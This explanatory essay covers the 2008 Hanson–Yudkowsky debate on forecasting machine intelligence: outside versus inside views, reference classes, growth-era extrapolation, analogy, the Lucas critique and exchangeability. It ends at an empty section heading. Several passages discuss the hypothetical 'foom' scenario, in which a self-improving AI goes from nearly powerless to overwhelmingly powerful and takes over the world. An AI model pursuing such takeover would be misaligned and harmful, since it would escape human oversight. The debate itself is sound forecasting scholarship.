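# Yudkowsky's "Failure by Analogy" and "The Outside View's Domain": the case against surface analogies in AI forecasting

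## The outside view and Hanson's forecast from past jumps in growth

"The Outside View's Domain" and "Failure by Analogy" are two 2008 blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. He argued that past cases support a prediction about a similar new case only when the same causes produce both. The posts were part of his long argument with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had forecast the effects of machine intelligence from earlier jumps in economic growth. They disagreed about how to forecast a technology that does not exist yet, and about how much the record of older technologies can help.

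Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic mistakes in people's thinking, where Hanson began posting in November 2006. Hanson had trained as a physicist and worked in the aerospace industry before taking a doctorate in social science, and he was an early promoter of markets in which people bet on whether a claim will turn out true. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later collected their posts in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for one AI system improving itself so that it goes very quickly from having little power to having overwhelming power.

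### Inside and outside views

The terms used in the dispute come from psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo set them out in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), a paper on how people and organisations take risks. Someone who takes an inside view forecasts a case by reasoning about its own parts, plans and causes, including the obstacles ahead. Someone who takes an outside view ignores those details and forecasts from the recorded outcomes of similar past cases, which are called the reference class.

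Kahneman and Lovallo explained the difference with a story, which the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints. In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how many more months the team would need to give the Ministry of Education a complete draft. The answers ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, to recall other teams at the same stage of building a curriculum from nothing. The expert replied that about 40 percent of those teams had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years to finish. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished some eight years later.

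In *Beware the 'inside view'*, a later retelling, Kahneman recalled that the expert's own written estimate had been as hopeful as everybody else's. The expert knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast. Kahneman also warned against making too much of the ending, and called the accuracy of the expert's figures in this case "surely a fluke". He based his case for the outside view on the general argument that a properly chosen reference class gives a forecaster a roughly correct estimate, which the forecaster can then adjust for what is special about the case.

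People often underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work has run late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, and Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured it among Canadian students. Students close to finishing an honours thesis predicted on average that they needed another 33.9 days, and took 55.5. Because a thesis is large and unfamiliar, the researchers next studied routine work such as class assignments, fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment. Students predicted 5.8 days for the coursework and took 10.7; they predicted 5.0 days for the chores and took 9.2. When another group thought aloud while predicting, about three-quarters of their remarks were about how the work ahead would go, and 7 percent were about past experience.

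Another experiment comes close to testing the outside view directly. Students had a week or two to complete a one-hour computer tutorial. Some of them first worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and described how that might happen. This group predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, while students who weren't prompted this way predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. But individual predictions were typically off by just under two days in both groups. Thinking about the past removed the optimism, making the guesses as likely to be too long as too short, but it didn't make them more accurate.

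Apart from the thesis, these were small tasks of a kind the students had done many times. Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for such tasks. In his post *Planning Fallacy*, he advised anyone whose project broadly resembles earlier ones to ask how long those took, and to believe the answer even if it was unwelcome.

### Growth eras and the next doubling time

Hanson wanted to take the method much further. In an October 2005 mailing list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking up how long similar innovations took. In June 2008 he applied the outside view to machine intelligence, first in an IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, and then in a blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*. He used "singularity" to mean an overwhelming departure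 from earlier trends, followed by fast and uneven change.

Hanson's reference class was the rare transitions between growth eras, periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. He left out individual inventions such as fire, writing and computers because each came within a growth era and didn't change that rate much. For the hunting era he used population as a stand-in for output. The population rose from about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago to about 4 million people ten thousand years ago. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years, which Hanson rounded to 250,000. For later eras he used economic historians' estimates of world product.

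| Growth era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 |

If the next transition resembled the last two, growth would speed up by a factor of between 60 and 250. Hanson concluded that the world economy would then take a week to a month to double. Dividing a doubling time of fifteen years by those factors gives a somewhat longer range, from about three weeks to three months.

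His range fits better with a number from an earlier essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hal Finney (2004) forwarded to the same mailing list. Hanson argued there that the transition from farming to industry was still incomplete, and that industry was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. Dividing six years by 60 gives about 37 days, and dividing it by 250 gives about 9 days. But this calculation mixes two estimates, because a six-year doubling time would make industry 150 times as fast as farming, not 60. In the 2004 essay, Hanson used speed-ups of 150 to 300 and forecast a doubling every 7 to 16 days. The forecast doubling time therefore varies about tenfold with the choice of inputs, but even the slowest forecast implies four doublings in a year, which would take sixty years at the 2008 rate.

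Hanson used the same series to estimate roughly when the next transition would come. Industry had already doubled more often than hunting or farming did, which suggested that a transition was overdue. Animal brains doubled in size sixteen times before humans appeared, and comparing industry with that era suggested a date of about 2075. If the transition were proportionally as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first visible departure from normal growth.

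Two transitions with usable data, and perhaps two earlier ones, are too few for reliable statistics, and Hanson did not claim otherwise. He thought it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". When Yudkowsky asked him in November 2008 how surprised he would be if the series broke, he put the chance of a break at between a quarter and a half.

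The growth series does not identify what will cause the next jump, so Hanson looked for an input large enough to matter. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up a small share of a rich economy, and he thought that even radical nanotechnology would only cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, which was under 10 percent of American output. Wages made up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so his candidate was machines that could do human mental work.

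Finney saw a conflict with another essay, in which Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even technologies as broadly useful as the computer, so no single technology was likely to bring about very fast growth quickly. Hanson's 2008 article offers a possible answer. Hanson argues there that machines had so far mostly raised the value of human workers, and that slow growth in the number of workers had held the economy back. Machines able to replace people in most jobs would remove that limit. Manufacturers could build a worker far faster than parents and schools can raise one, the price of workers would fall along with the price of computing, and a faster-growing economy would spend more on better computers. None of these steps requires the machines to be smarter than people or to redesign themselves.

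This part of the case is an inside view, since it reasons from causes. Hanson had said in 2004 that he needed it because a forecast of an economy that doubles every week or two is hard to take seriously without at least a sketch of how it could happen.

### Why he expected no "basement AI"

Some of Hanson's readers feared that an AI in someone's basement might grow powerful enough within weeks to take over the world. Hanson agreed that whoever enters a new growth era first gains on everyone else, but he thought this advantage had shrunk with each past transition. He offered three explanations for the decline in *Outside View of Singularity*.

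The first explanation concerns generations. Suppose pioneers keep their lead for a fixed fraction of a doubling time before others hit on similar innovations. At 25 years to a generation, one doubling lasted 10,000 generations under hunting, 36 under farming and less than one under industry, so the pioneers' descendants have had fewer and fewer generations in which to crowd out their neighbours. Hanson conceded that this explanation is sensitive to changes in generation times. That concession is serious when the newcomers are machines, because a factory can copy them at will.

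Hanson thought the other two trends more robust. When groups cannot share what they know, a new advantage spreads only as its holders displace everyone else, as happens when one species has a better brain than another. Farmers and manufacturers can imitate one another, so new ideas can spread without displacement. Groups that depend on each other also find it harder to displace each other. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained far more on outsiders. Because the world economy is interdependent on a still larger scale, Hanson expected only moderate inequality from the next transition. A commenter under the post objected that AI is different because its owner can keep the code on a private server, where rivals would find it very hard to copy.

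In November Hanson added the case of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. He understood earlier than almost anyone what such tools would look like, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a small group working alone would miss most of them.

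### Hanson's distrust of inside views

Hanson expected to hear that machine intelligence is a special case, a kind of reply he had distrusted for some time. In "Beware the Inside View", a July 2007 post that Arjun Panickssery reprints in the collection *Our Thinking*, he described doing a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle. Several times he felt sure he had tried a piece in every possible place, and was tempted to conclude that many pieces were missing or came from another box. In the end one piece was missing and none was extra. He remembered the same feeling from learning to program, when he would check his code, find nothing wrong and suspect the compiler, though the fault was almost always his own. In both cases, how such suspicions usually turn out was a better guide than his careful inspection of the puzzle or the code.

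Errors also accumulate in detailed scenarios about the future. A story with ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely, has only about a 35 percent chance of coming true. Hanson suspected that people take an inside view partly because it lets them show off what they know. He recalled dot-com enthusiasts explaining that the old rules did not apply to the new economy. He was content with rough statistics instead, and had argued on the mailing list that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, much as simple linear models often beat expert intuition although the world is not linear.

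On 22 June 2008, two days after the post on the singularity, he asked when an inside view deserves more trust. He admitted that little seemed to be known about this. But he pointed out that anyone who sets aside an outside view because inside views do better on some type of problem is making a claim about a class of forecasts, and that claim is itself an outside view.

In a passage Hanson quoted in 2007, Kahneman and Lovallo called the outside view a conservative approach that does well with common events but will fail to predict extreme and exceptional ones. This is a problem for Hanson's forecast, because a new growth era would be highly exceptional. He got around it by building a reference class entirely out of exceptional events, which left him with only a handful of cases.

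### The size of the disagreement in November 2008

When their debate began in earnest, Hanson listed his points of agreement with Yudkowsky in a post of 18 November 2008, which they include in their book. He wrote that both thought machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, considered it more likely than not within a century, and wanted some people to work on making it "friendly". Both also regarded long-term historical trends as suggestive but not strongly so.

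Yudkowsky and Hanson differed modestly over which kind of machine intelligence would come first. Yudkowsky thought AI that programmers write directly was more likely, while Hanson thought whole brain emulation was. In whole brain emulation, researchers scan a particular human brain in fine detail, model how each type of neuron part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a computer. Hanson guessed from trends in the relevant technologies that this would take about two to six decades. For hand-coded AI, he accepted the opinion of most older researchers in the field, who thought success was many decades off.

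Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about foom, the idea that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this at less than 1 percent and judged that Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent.

Hanson allowed that the growth series had a substantial chance of failing, so his low figure cannot come from the series alone. It also rests on his reading of how innovations spread and on concepts that economists had used to study growth across many different periods. He complained that Yudkowsky relied instead on his own concepts, which no wider community of analysts had yet adopted or tested on a range of events.

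## Yudkowsky's reply: resemblance is no guide when the causes differ

Yudkowsky answered Hanson's forecast on 21 June 2008, the day after it appeared, with a post that never mentions AI. *The Outside View's Domain* is an imaginary dialogue about life after death. It begins from a passage in the *Phaedo* where Plato argues that waking and sleep are opposites and each comes from the other. Since life and death are also opposites, he concludes that the living must come from the dead, and that souls must therefore exist in Hades. Yudkowsky imagined that Plato had also read modern research on planning, and gave him a stubborn critic called Phaecrinon.

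### Sleep, candles and the first Moon landing

Phaecrinon objects that dying is different from falling asleep. Plato replies that the outside view forbids this kind of objection. He argues that a software manager who expects to finish on time also says his project is different, because he has better programmers, and research shows that such people finish late. When Phaecrinon points out that Kahneman compared cases almost as alike as flips of one coin, Plato accuses him of finding yet another difference.

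Phaecrinon then brings up the engineers behind the first Moon landing. Very few of the possible arrangements of metal, tubes and explosive fuel will land on the Moon, and the engineers had to know in advance which design would, with no earlier landings to take statistics from. Plato says they relied on each screw behaving as screws always had. Phaecrinon agrees but replies that they used that knowledge to build a detailed model of a new whole, which is an inside view. Plato falls back on a rule much like Hanson's, that people should trust inside views only where such views have a record of success. Phaecrinon takes this as an admission that the outside view has a limited domain. If the record of engineers can exempt engineering from the outside view, he says, then the poor record of Greek philosophers should discourage anyone from applying it across processes with different internal workings.

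Yudkowsky proposes using the outside view only where much the same process, which he calls the causal generator, produces both the past cases and the new one. Kahneman's team wrote its textbook in much the same way as other textbook writers and faced the same sorts of unforeseen delay, and one year's Christmas shopping is much like the next. But someone who always finishes the shopping a day before Christmas shouldn't conclude that they will finish a textbook a day before its deadline.

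Plato has a good answer, which is that the inference sounds foolish only because we already know how late textbooks run. The first textbook writer could have argued just as confidently that shoppers have to cope with traffic and crowds while an author controls his own work, so the book should be done with more time to spare. Phaecrinon doesn't refute this and falls back on the weaker claim that we should be less confident the more the cases differ. Someone who has watched many people sleep can predict that another person will sleep for about eight hours, but should be less sure about a cat, and less sure still about death. Plato accepts this but adds that a poor estimate may still be the best one available.

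Phaecrinon replies by comparing death to a candle, which burns down, goes out and does not light again the next day. On that comparison death is permanent, whereas comparing it to sleep would make it temporary. Plato thinks his own comparison is self-evident because a man grows strong and then weak, just as the Sun rises and sinks, and he calls all such things cyclical processes. Phaecrinon answers that giving several different things the same name doesn't make them random draws from the same barrel. In a 2005 reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky had similarly distinguished looking up statistics from selecting analogies.

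Two people who start from different reference classes, each self-evident to the person using it, have no way to settle their disagreement. Watching more candles or more sleepers will not show which resemblance matters, and each can accuse the other of ignoring the outside view. If they argued about what happens inside a person who dies, they would at least be making testable claims. Phaecrinon doesn't promise that they would succeed. He calls predicting a textbook from other textbooks a straightforward problem, reasoning about the insides of something new and strange a difficult one, and arguing from surface resemblance a hopeless one. Yudkowsky gave the last word to Plato, who fairly objects that people may find it easier to argue about causes and still agree on something false, while one of two clashing outside views was closer to the truth.

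In his response, *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had offered a parable instead of speaking plainly, and denied having said that outside views always win. He thought the two kinds of view usually deserve about equal weight. He agreed that outside views become less useful in a poorly understood subject, because analysts disagree more about which past cases to include. But inside views become less useful too, because analysts also disagree more about which causes matter and how strongly. The dialogue's only argument that outside views lose more of their usefulness is the claim that disputes about causes are easier to settle.

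In the comments under *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky told Hanson that his economic principles were deep when applied to human economies, but doubted that they carried over to an economy humans no longer ran. He wrote that "a deep principle times a surface analogy equals a surface analogy". A conclusion that depends on both the principle and the analogy can't be more probable than the weaker of the two.

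### Lemon-glazed lead, abacuses and aircraft

"Surface Analogies and Deep Causes" followed on 22 June, and "Failure by Analogy" on 18 November. Yudkowsky aimed both posts mainly at people who expected a design to think because it resembled a brain. The design was usually a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. He compared their reasoning to the magical belief that things that look alike share powers, so that pouring water on the ground brings rain. A medieval alchemist coats a lump of lead with lemon glaze because the glaze is yellow like gold, but the lead remains lead. The alchemist is relying on a surface analogy, expecting two things to behave alike because they share a visible feature, without being able to explain why that feature matters.

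An abacus can add, and the beads of solder on a circuit board look a little like the beads of an abacus, but the circuit board can add for a different reason. Its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors will carry it out if each works as specified. The board would work equally well if nobody had ever made an abacus. If it outputs 2 + 2 = 5, the designer can find and correct the mistake. Someone who builds a large network, hopes for intelligence and gets none has no particular mistake to look for, because the design rested only on resemblance.

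Yudkowsky also thought that neural networks bear little resemblance to brains. He wrote that the units in a network are as much like real neurons as a ball bearing is like a foot, and that earthworms have neurons too. He was equally dismissive of the idea that a computer would be intelligent if it performed as many operations per second as there are signals between brain cells. Neural networks have since become the basis of the leading AI systems, so of all his examples, this one is the most open to challenge.

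Yudkowsky used the Wright brothers to illustrate the method he preferred. Earlier inventors had built machines with flapping wings because birds fly that way. According to him, the Wrights looked at birds too, but the calculations they used to predict that their aircraft would fly didn't mention birds. He was only "fairly confident" of this, and the brothers also measured the lift of model wings in a wind tunnel. This is consistent with his argument, since the engineers in the dialogue also measure the parts and calculate the whole. He suggested asking designers to explain a machine to someone who has never seen the thing it resembles. The Wrights could have said that the wings push air downward as the aircraft moves forward, and that this holds it up. He doubted that anyone who promised a thinking machine could explain it without pointing to a human brain.

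Yudkowsky judged a prediction by how shocked the forecaster could justifiably be if it failed. Astronomers have followed the planets for centuries and have confirmed general relativity with great precision. If they calculated where Mercury would be on 1 July 2009 and found it that day in the orbit of Mars, they would have every right to be astonished. Suppose someone else expects house prices to hold up next year because they haven't fallen in twenty years. He wrote that reality can easily answer such an argument with "So what?". Both forecasts extend a past pattern, but only the astronomers know what keeps it going, so the house-price forecaster has no right to be shocked if prices fall.

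Some readers objected that all this amounts to "prefer better analogies". In *Seq Rerun Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, MinibearRex (2012) reprinted a summary close to that reading, in which reasoning from one thing to another works only if the two are especially similar "on a deep level". The objection has some merit, because Yudkowsky himself treated the reliability of analogy as a matter of degree. Analogy becomes less reliable as the things compared become more complex, as success requires narrower conditions, and as the person making the comparison understands less. A log that bridged one river is a reason to try a log at the next, but nobody can build a toaster oven by that kind of reasoning. He also wrote that no law makes two things that share one property share another. That rules out only certainty, and arguments from analogy generally give their conclusions only some support,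 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*.

Yudkowsky's advice still differs from looking for a better analogy, meaning a past case that shares more features with the new one. He wanted to know which features produce the result. A designer who knows that no longer needs the past case, just as the maker of the circuit board doesn't need the abacus. Finding more shared features can't replace this knowledge, because a single difference in the wrong place can outweigh all of them. Two computations with the same rules and the same data must give the same output, but if one bit of the data changes, the outputs may have nothing in common.

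Readers also defended analogies as sources of guesses, and Yudkowsky largely agreed. He wrote that analogy works much better in mathematics than in science, because a mathematician can separately prove an idea that an old theorem suggested. Mathematicians can also see all of what they are working on, and they soon learn which comparisons lead nowhere. In a follow-up post, *Failure By Affective Analogy*, he allowed that flapping wings had been "worth trying once". The quality of the reasoning matters more in forecasting machine intelligence, because a forecaster cannot check a guess before the event, whereas an inventor can test one by building the machine.

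### Three domains, and what makes a pattern "surface"

In *The Weak Inside View*, published the same day as "Failure by Analogy", Yudkowsky (2008) divided forecasting problems into three domains. The table lists each domain with the signs that, according to the earlier dialogue, a forecaster can use to recognise it.

| Problem | Method | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The whole is new, but every part behaves in a precisely predictable way, as in the first Moon rocket | Strong inside view: calculate the outcome | People routinely predict results with great precision |
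| People have done causally similar things many times, with optimistic plans and unforeseen trouble | Outside view: expect the usual spread of results | Precise prediction fails, and forecasts err towards optimism |
| The thing is new and the underlying causes have changed | Weak inside view: reason about the causes, and draw loose conclusions only where the support is lopsided | People cannot agree on what resembles what |

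Yudkowsky placed advanced AI among the problems where the causes have changed. He was surprised when Hanson suggested checking his theory against past growth rates, because it had never occurred to him that the theory should produce numbers. He could say that progress ought to speed up, but not that a doubling time should halve. One reader objected that a prediction without a date can never fail. Yudkowsky called this an obvious problem, but he had no honest way to produce a date.

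Hanson kept asking what distinguished "surface" from "deep" reasoning. Yudkowsky answered that he grew suspicious when someone extended a pattern past a change in its causes, or in his terms generalised "a level N feature across a shift in level N−1 causes". Whether a pattern is safe to extend therefore depends on the forecast. *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* illustrates this with a restaurant. A diner who has enjoyed the same dish twenty times can expect to enjoy it again until the restaurant changes its cook or its supplier. After that, only someone who knows what made the dish good can tell whether the change matters.

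Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every eighteen months to two years. He would not have bet against anyone who extended the graph from 2008 to 2015, because the same sort of engineers would still be doing the work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it to a time when $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Machines that powerful might do the engineering themselves, whereas every point on the existing graph comes from engineers who think at human speed.

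Suppose better-designed minds that think a million times as fast take over from human engineers, so that they do eighteen months of thinking in about 47 seconds. Computing power would not double every 47 seconds, because experiments and factories take time that faster thought cannot remove. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the new pace, and he allowed that computing power might rise quickly to the limits of physics and stop there. He predicted only that progress would be faster than under human engineers, and said he would be "downright indignant" if it turned out slower.

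In the comments under *The Weak Inside View*, a reader named Russell defended the graph. He wrote that engineers already used computers to design and check new chips, and that each generation needed more of this help just to keep the doubling time steady, because the problems kept getting harder, which nobody had foreseen. He named two projects that had failed because they planned on progress faster or slower than the graph. Yudkowsky replied that ten years at a million times human speed amount to ten million years of thought, in which chips would become only a hundred times faster if the graph held. But he admitted that he did not know how to take the argument further. This is awkward for him, because he and Russell were arguing about causes and still got stuck, much as Plato and Phaecrinon had over sleep and candles.

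He put the same challenge to Hanson about the growth eras, asking why the past transitions had happened, why they resembled one another, and whether the same causes were still at work. Hanson gave the series a 1/4 to 1/2 chance of breaking, so a break would bring, in his words, "only one or two bits of surprise." In information theory, an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise. One coin landing heads (probability 1/2) carries 1 bit, and two coins both landing heads (probability 1/4) carries 2 bits. Hanson put the chance of a foom below 1 percent, so a foom would carry more than 6.6 bits.

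Hanson passes the test of how shocked a forecaster may be, at least for the growth series, because he claimed so little certainty for it. Yudkowsky wondered how often a weak inside view had beaten a surface extrapolation when the two conflicted, but admitted that he could not think of a historical case.

### Faster engineers and the Lucas critique

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky accepted that psychological research on planning is a good reason to ignore a student who says that this time will be different. He thought it a much weaker reason to rely only on Hanson's growth series and distrust every argument about how a self-improving AI would work. Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion, and had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussion, but held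 that the June 2008 post had done so.

Yudkowsky (2013) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He recalled asking Kurzweil why the graph should stay the same once computers were far more powerful than brains. Kurzweil answered on the spot that superintelligent machines would be what kept Moore's law going, and seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might rise as fast as the machines' abilities. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the two to rise together. He took the graph to show how fast human engineers had solved a series of increasingly hard problems, so faster engineers should solve them sooner.

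A deliberately naive calculation shows the effect. Suppose computing speed doubles with every eighteen months of the researchers' thinking time, and the researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. If the researchers speed up continuously instead, their accumulated thinking time *y* obeys the equation *y*′ = e^*y*, whose solution *y* = −log(*c* − *t*) becomes infinite at a finite time *c*. With the same starting rate, *c* is about 26 months.

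Yudkowsky did not believe these numbers, and physical limits would intervene. He took from them only the qualitative lesson that research should go substantially faster. Elsewhere in the paper he notes that Intel had spent exponentially more money and researcher-hours on successive generations of chips, which weakens the calculation further. The historical doubling time depended on this growing effort, and a fixed group of researchers would have been slower.

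Yudkowsky connected the argument with the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, a relation called the Phillips curve. It seemed to offer governments more jobs in exchange for more inflation. But the observations came from a time when the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped doing so in order to lower unemployment, employers and workers began to expect continuing inflation and adjusted to it, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded in 1976 that anyone predicting the effects of a new policy should model things the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences, technology and the limits on resources. Economists call these microfoundations.

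In Yudkowsky's view, Moore's law is like the Phillips curve, and the arrival of faster, larger or better-designed minds is like the change in policy. The Phillips curve also provides half of the historical example he could not name in 2008, because it was a well-measured pattern that failed when its causes changed. The other half would be a forecaster who reasoned loosely about those causes beforehand and got the direction right.

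Yudkowsky applied the critique to Hanson's picture of an economy full of copied human minds. Copying adds workers, and he expected more workers to matter less than faster or larger minds, and much less than better-designed ones. He argued that no number of chimpanzees can match one human's intellectual output. A forecast that counts only the extra workers should therefore be too low. Hanson replied to a draft that he had left these factors out of a formal model but did not think them negligible, and that every model leaves out something important. Yudkowsky agreed that all models do this, but maintained that these omissions all pushed the estimate in the same direction.

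Yudkowsky still wanted to use history as evidence for choosing among causal models. Growth curves come in many shapes. A chess program needs several times as much computing power to search each additional move ahead, whereas human ancestors do not seem to have needed ever longer periods of evolution for each gain in intelligence. Someone looking for a reference class has to pick the record that best matches AI. Yudkowsky proposed looking for a single account, consistent with all the records, of how intelligence and effort produce results.

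Yudkowsky also had two practical complaints about reference classes. The first was that people kept choosing different ones. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose economic transitions, and one LessWrong writer chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. The second was that each then drew a more definite answer than Yudkowsky thought the evidence could support, such as a doubling time of between a month and a year. He noticed that this second complaint came close to saying that nobody else could know because he didn't, and he told readers to be suspicious of it. He also conceded that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data, and that curves nobody can observe directly leave plenty of room for error.

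## The first disagreement: who decides which cases are similar

Yudkowsky objected to other people's reference classes long before 2013. In October 2005, he wrote on the extropy-chat mailing list that no past situation resembled AI closely enough to give an outside view of when it would arrive. He thought the method needed data that were close to independent and identically distributed, meaning that the same process produces every case and no case influences another. Hanson answered that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such condition, and he proposed a reference class made up of past predictions of events that the forecaster called unprecedented. A researcher could count how many came true and how long they took. A regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once, could allow for differences among the predictions.

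Yudkowsky replied that anyone who builds a reference class after asking the question will build it to suit the answer. Hanson already had a good idea of what a class of unprecedented predictions would show. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had a list of unprecedented predictions, so whoever compiled one would have to rely on memory, and someone who expected such predictions to fail would remember the failures. The class for Kahneman's curriculum team had been obvious, and an expert could recall what happened to similar teams. Yudkowsky declined to define "obvious" because he thought a list of criteria would only give people more points to argue in their own favour.

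This gives two people who disagree about what is obvious no way to settle it. Hanson quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people normally treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar ones. Kahneman's story supports Hanson, since the curriculum expert knew about the other teams but didn't think of them until someone asked. But the expert didn't have to decide what counted as a curriculum team, whereas Hanson's researcher would have to judge whether each prediction was really of something unprecedented. The researcher could answer the charge of choosing cases to fit a conclusion by setting the rules for inclusion before looking at any outcomes, but that wouldn't show that AI belongs with the cases chosen.

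### Exchangeability

The statistical condition of exchangeability fits the dispute better than independence, which is stronger than an outside view needs. Cases are exchangeable for a forecaster if shuffling the outcomes among them doesn't change the probability the forecaster assigns to the whole set. In symbols, *p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) stays the same for every reordering of the *x*'s.

Suppose someone draws balls from a barrel, putting each one back, without knowing what proportion are red. Each red ball gives them reason to expect more red, so they can't treat the draws as independent. But the order of the colours doesn't matter, so the draws are exchangeable. If they start by thinking all proportions equally likely and then see *k* red balls in *n* draws, the chance that the next ball is red is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After nine reds in ten draws, it is 10/12, or about 83 percent. The mathematician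 Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster who regards an endless series of yes-or-no cases as exchangeable must treat it like draws from a barrel of unknown composition.

The formula works only if the next ball comes from the same barrel, and the first ten draws can't establish that. A forecaster has to judge it from other knowledge about where the balls come from. Yudkowsky requires the same causal generator, which in effect means that the forecaster must have good grounds for this judgment.

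Hanson's regression loosens the condition, because cases need to be exchangeable only after the forecaster adjusts for their recorded differences. But a regression needs enough cases to estimate the effect of each difference. Hanson had two measured speed-ups in economic growth, and a straight line fits any two points, whether or not the trend is real. He was right to say in 2005 that one can do statistics on any dataset by choosing a family of models, giving each a starting probability and updating on the data, but with so few data the answer depends mostly on those choices of models and probabilities.

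### The hammer and the hemlock

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, a November 2008 post included in his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson tried to move the argument away from "surface" and "deep" similarities. He used "abstraction" to mean a description that drops some details of a thing so that people can compare it with others for a given purpose. His main example is a hammer. Someone who wants to know how hard it hits needs its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil. Someone who has to carry it in a tool kit needs its volume and mass, and someone who wants to hang it on a wall needs its texture and colours. A mask might match the hammer in texture and colour, which is useful to know when decorating a wall but not when working out how hard the hammer is to carry.

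A feature can therefore be relevant to a purpose, but not deep in itself. Hanson argued that research on innovation and economic growth supplied relevant abstractions for the arrival of machine minds, and that in those terms the arrival resembled the appearance of humans, farming and industry. Thousands of researchers had tested these ideas over decades, whereas Yudkowsky's main concept, optimization (a search through possible designs or plans for the rare good ones), had no such record.

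Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that an abstraction is already a prediction, since it determines which things people lump together. He wrote that to use the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there", and he wanted to know how Hanson had chosen the grouping. Someone may predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people who drank it died, or because they know that coniine, a chemical in hemlock, blocks the signals from nerves to muscles. The second prediction doesn't require having seen a poisoning.

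Yudkowsky thought the hammer example supported his point too. Hanson had said that volume and mass are what matter in a tool kit, but a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and would be a great nuisance to carry. Anyone who imagines packing the kit can see that shape matters as well. He argued that people correct their abstractions by thinking about causes, so Hanson must have relied on a weak inside view to put farming and AI in one class, even if he used statistics afterwards. A commenter on the LessWrong post *outside view as the main debiasing technique* later made the same point, saying that one needs an inside-view model to place anything in a reference class.

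Causal modelling also depends on inference from past cases to new ones. Yudkowsky's chemist can predict the effect of coniine only because "I've seen lots of organic molecules and I know how they behave." Under Hanson's post, Yudkowsky made the more general claim that causal modelling can handle an unprecedented whole if its parts are sufficiently similar to familiar parts. So the chemist and the person who counts poisonings both rely on a reference class, but the chemist's has far more members, and they are far more alike. The chemist therefore has better grounds for treating the new case as exchangeable with the old ones.

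This reply doesn't refute Hanson's hammer example, because Yudkowsky also believed that what counts as deep depends on the forecast. Yudkowsky's question about where the grouping comes from also still stands, because economists tested their concepts on economies in which humans did the thinking, and that record can't by itself show that the concepts will work when machines do it. But Hanson could fairly ask which familiar parts Yudkowsky was reasoning from. A chemist can reason from knowledge of molecules, and nobody in 2008 had comparable knowledge of the parts of a self-improving AI. One reader complained that the hemlock example compared a five-year-old's reasoning with a graduate's, and that the real issue was how much either man knew about the mechanics.

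Yudkowsky's example of an event that no trend could have predicted has the same weakness. In another post from that week, he described the first self-copying molecule, which appeared after billions of years without one. He wrote that only detailed causal reasoning could have anticipated what followed, but admitted that he probably would not have guessed it himself and might have expected the copies to fill their tidal pool and stop.

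### Reference class tennis

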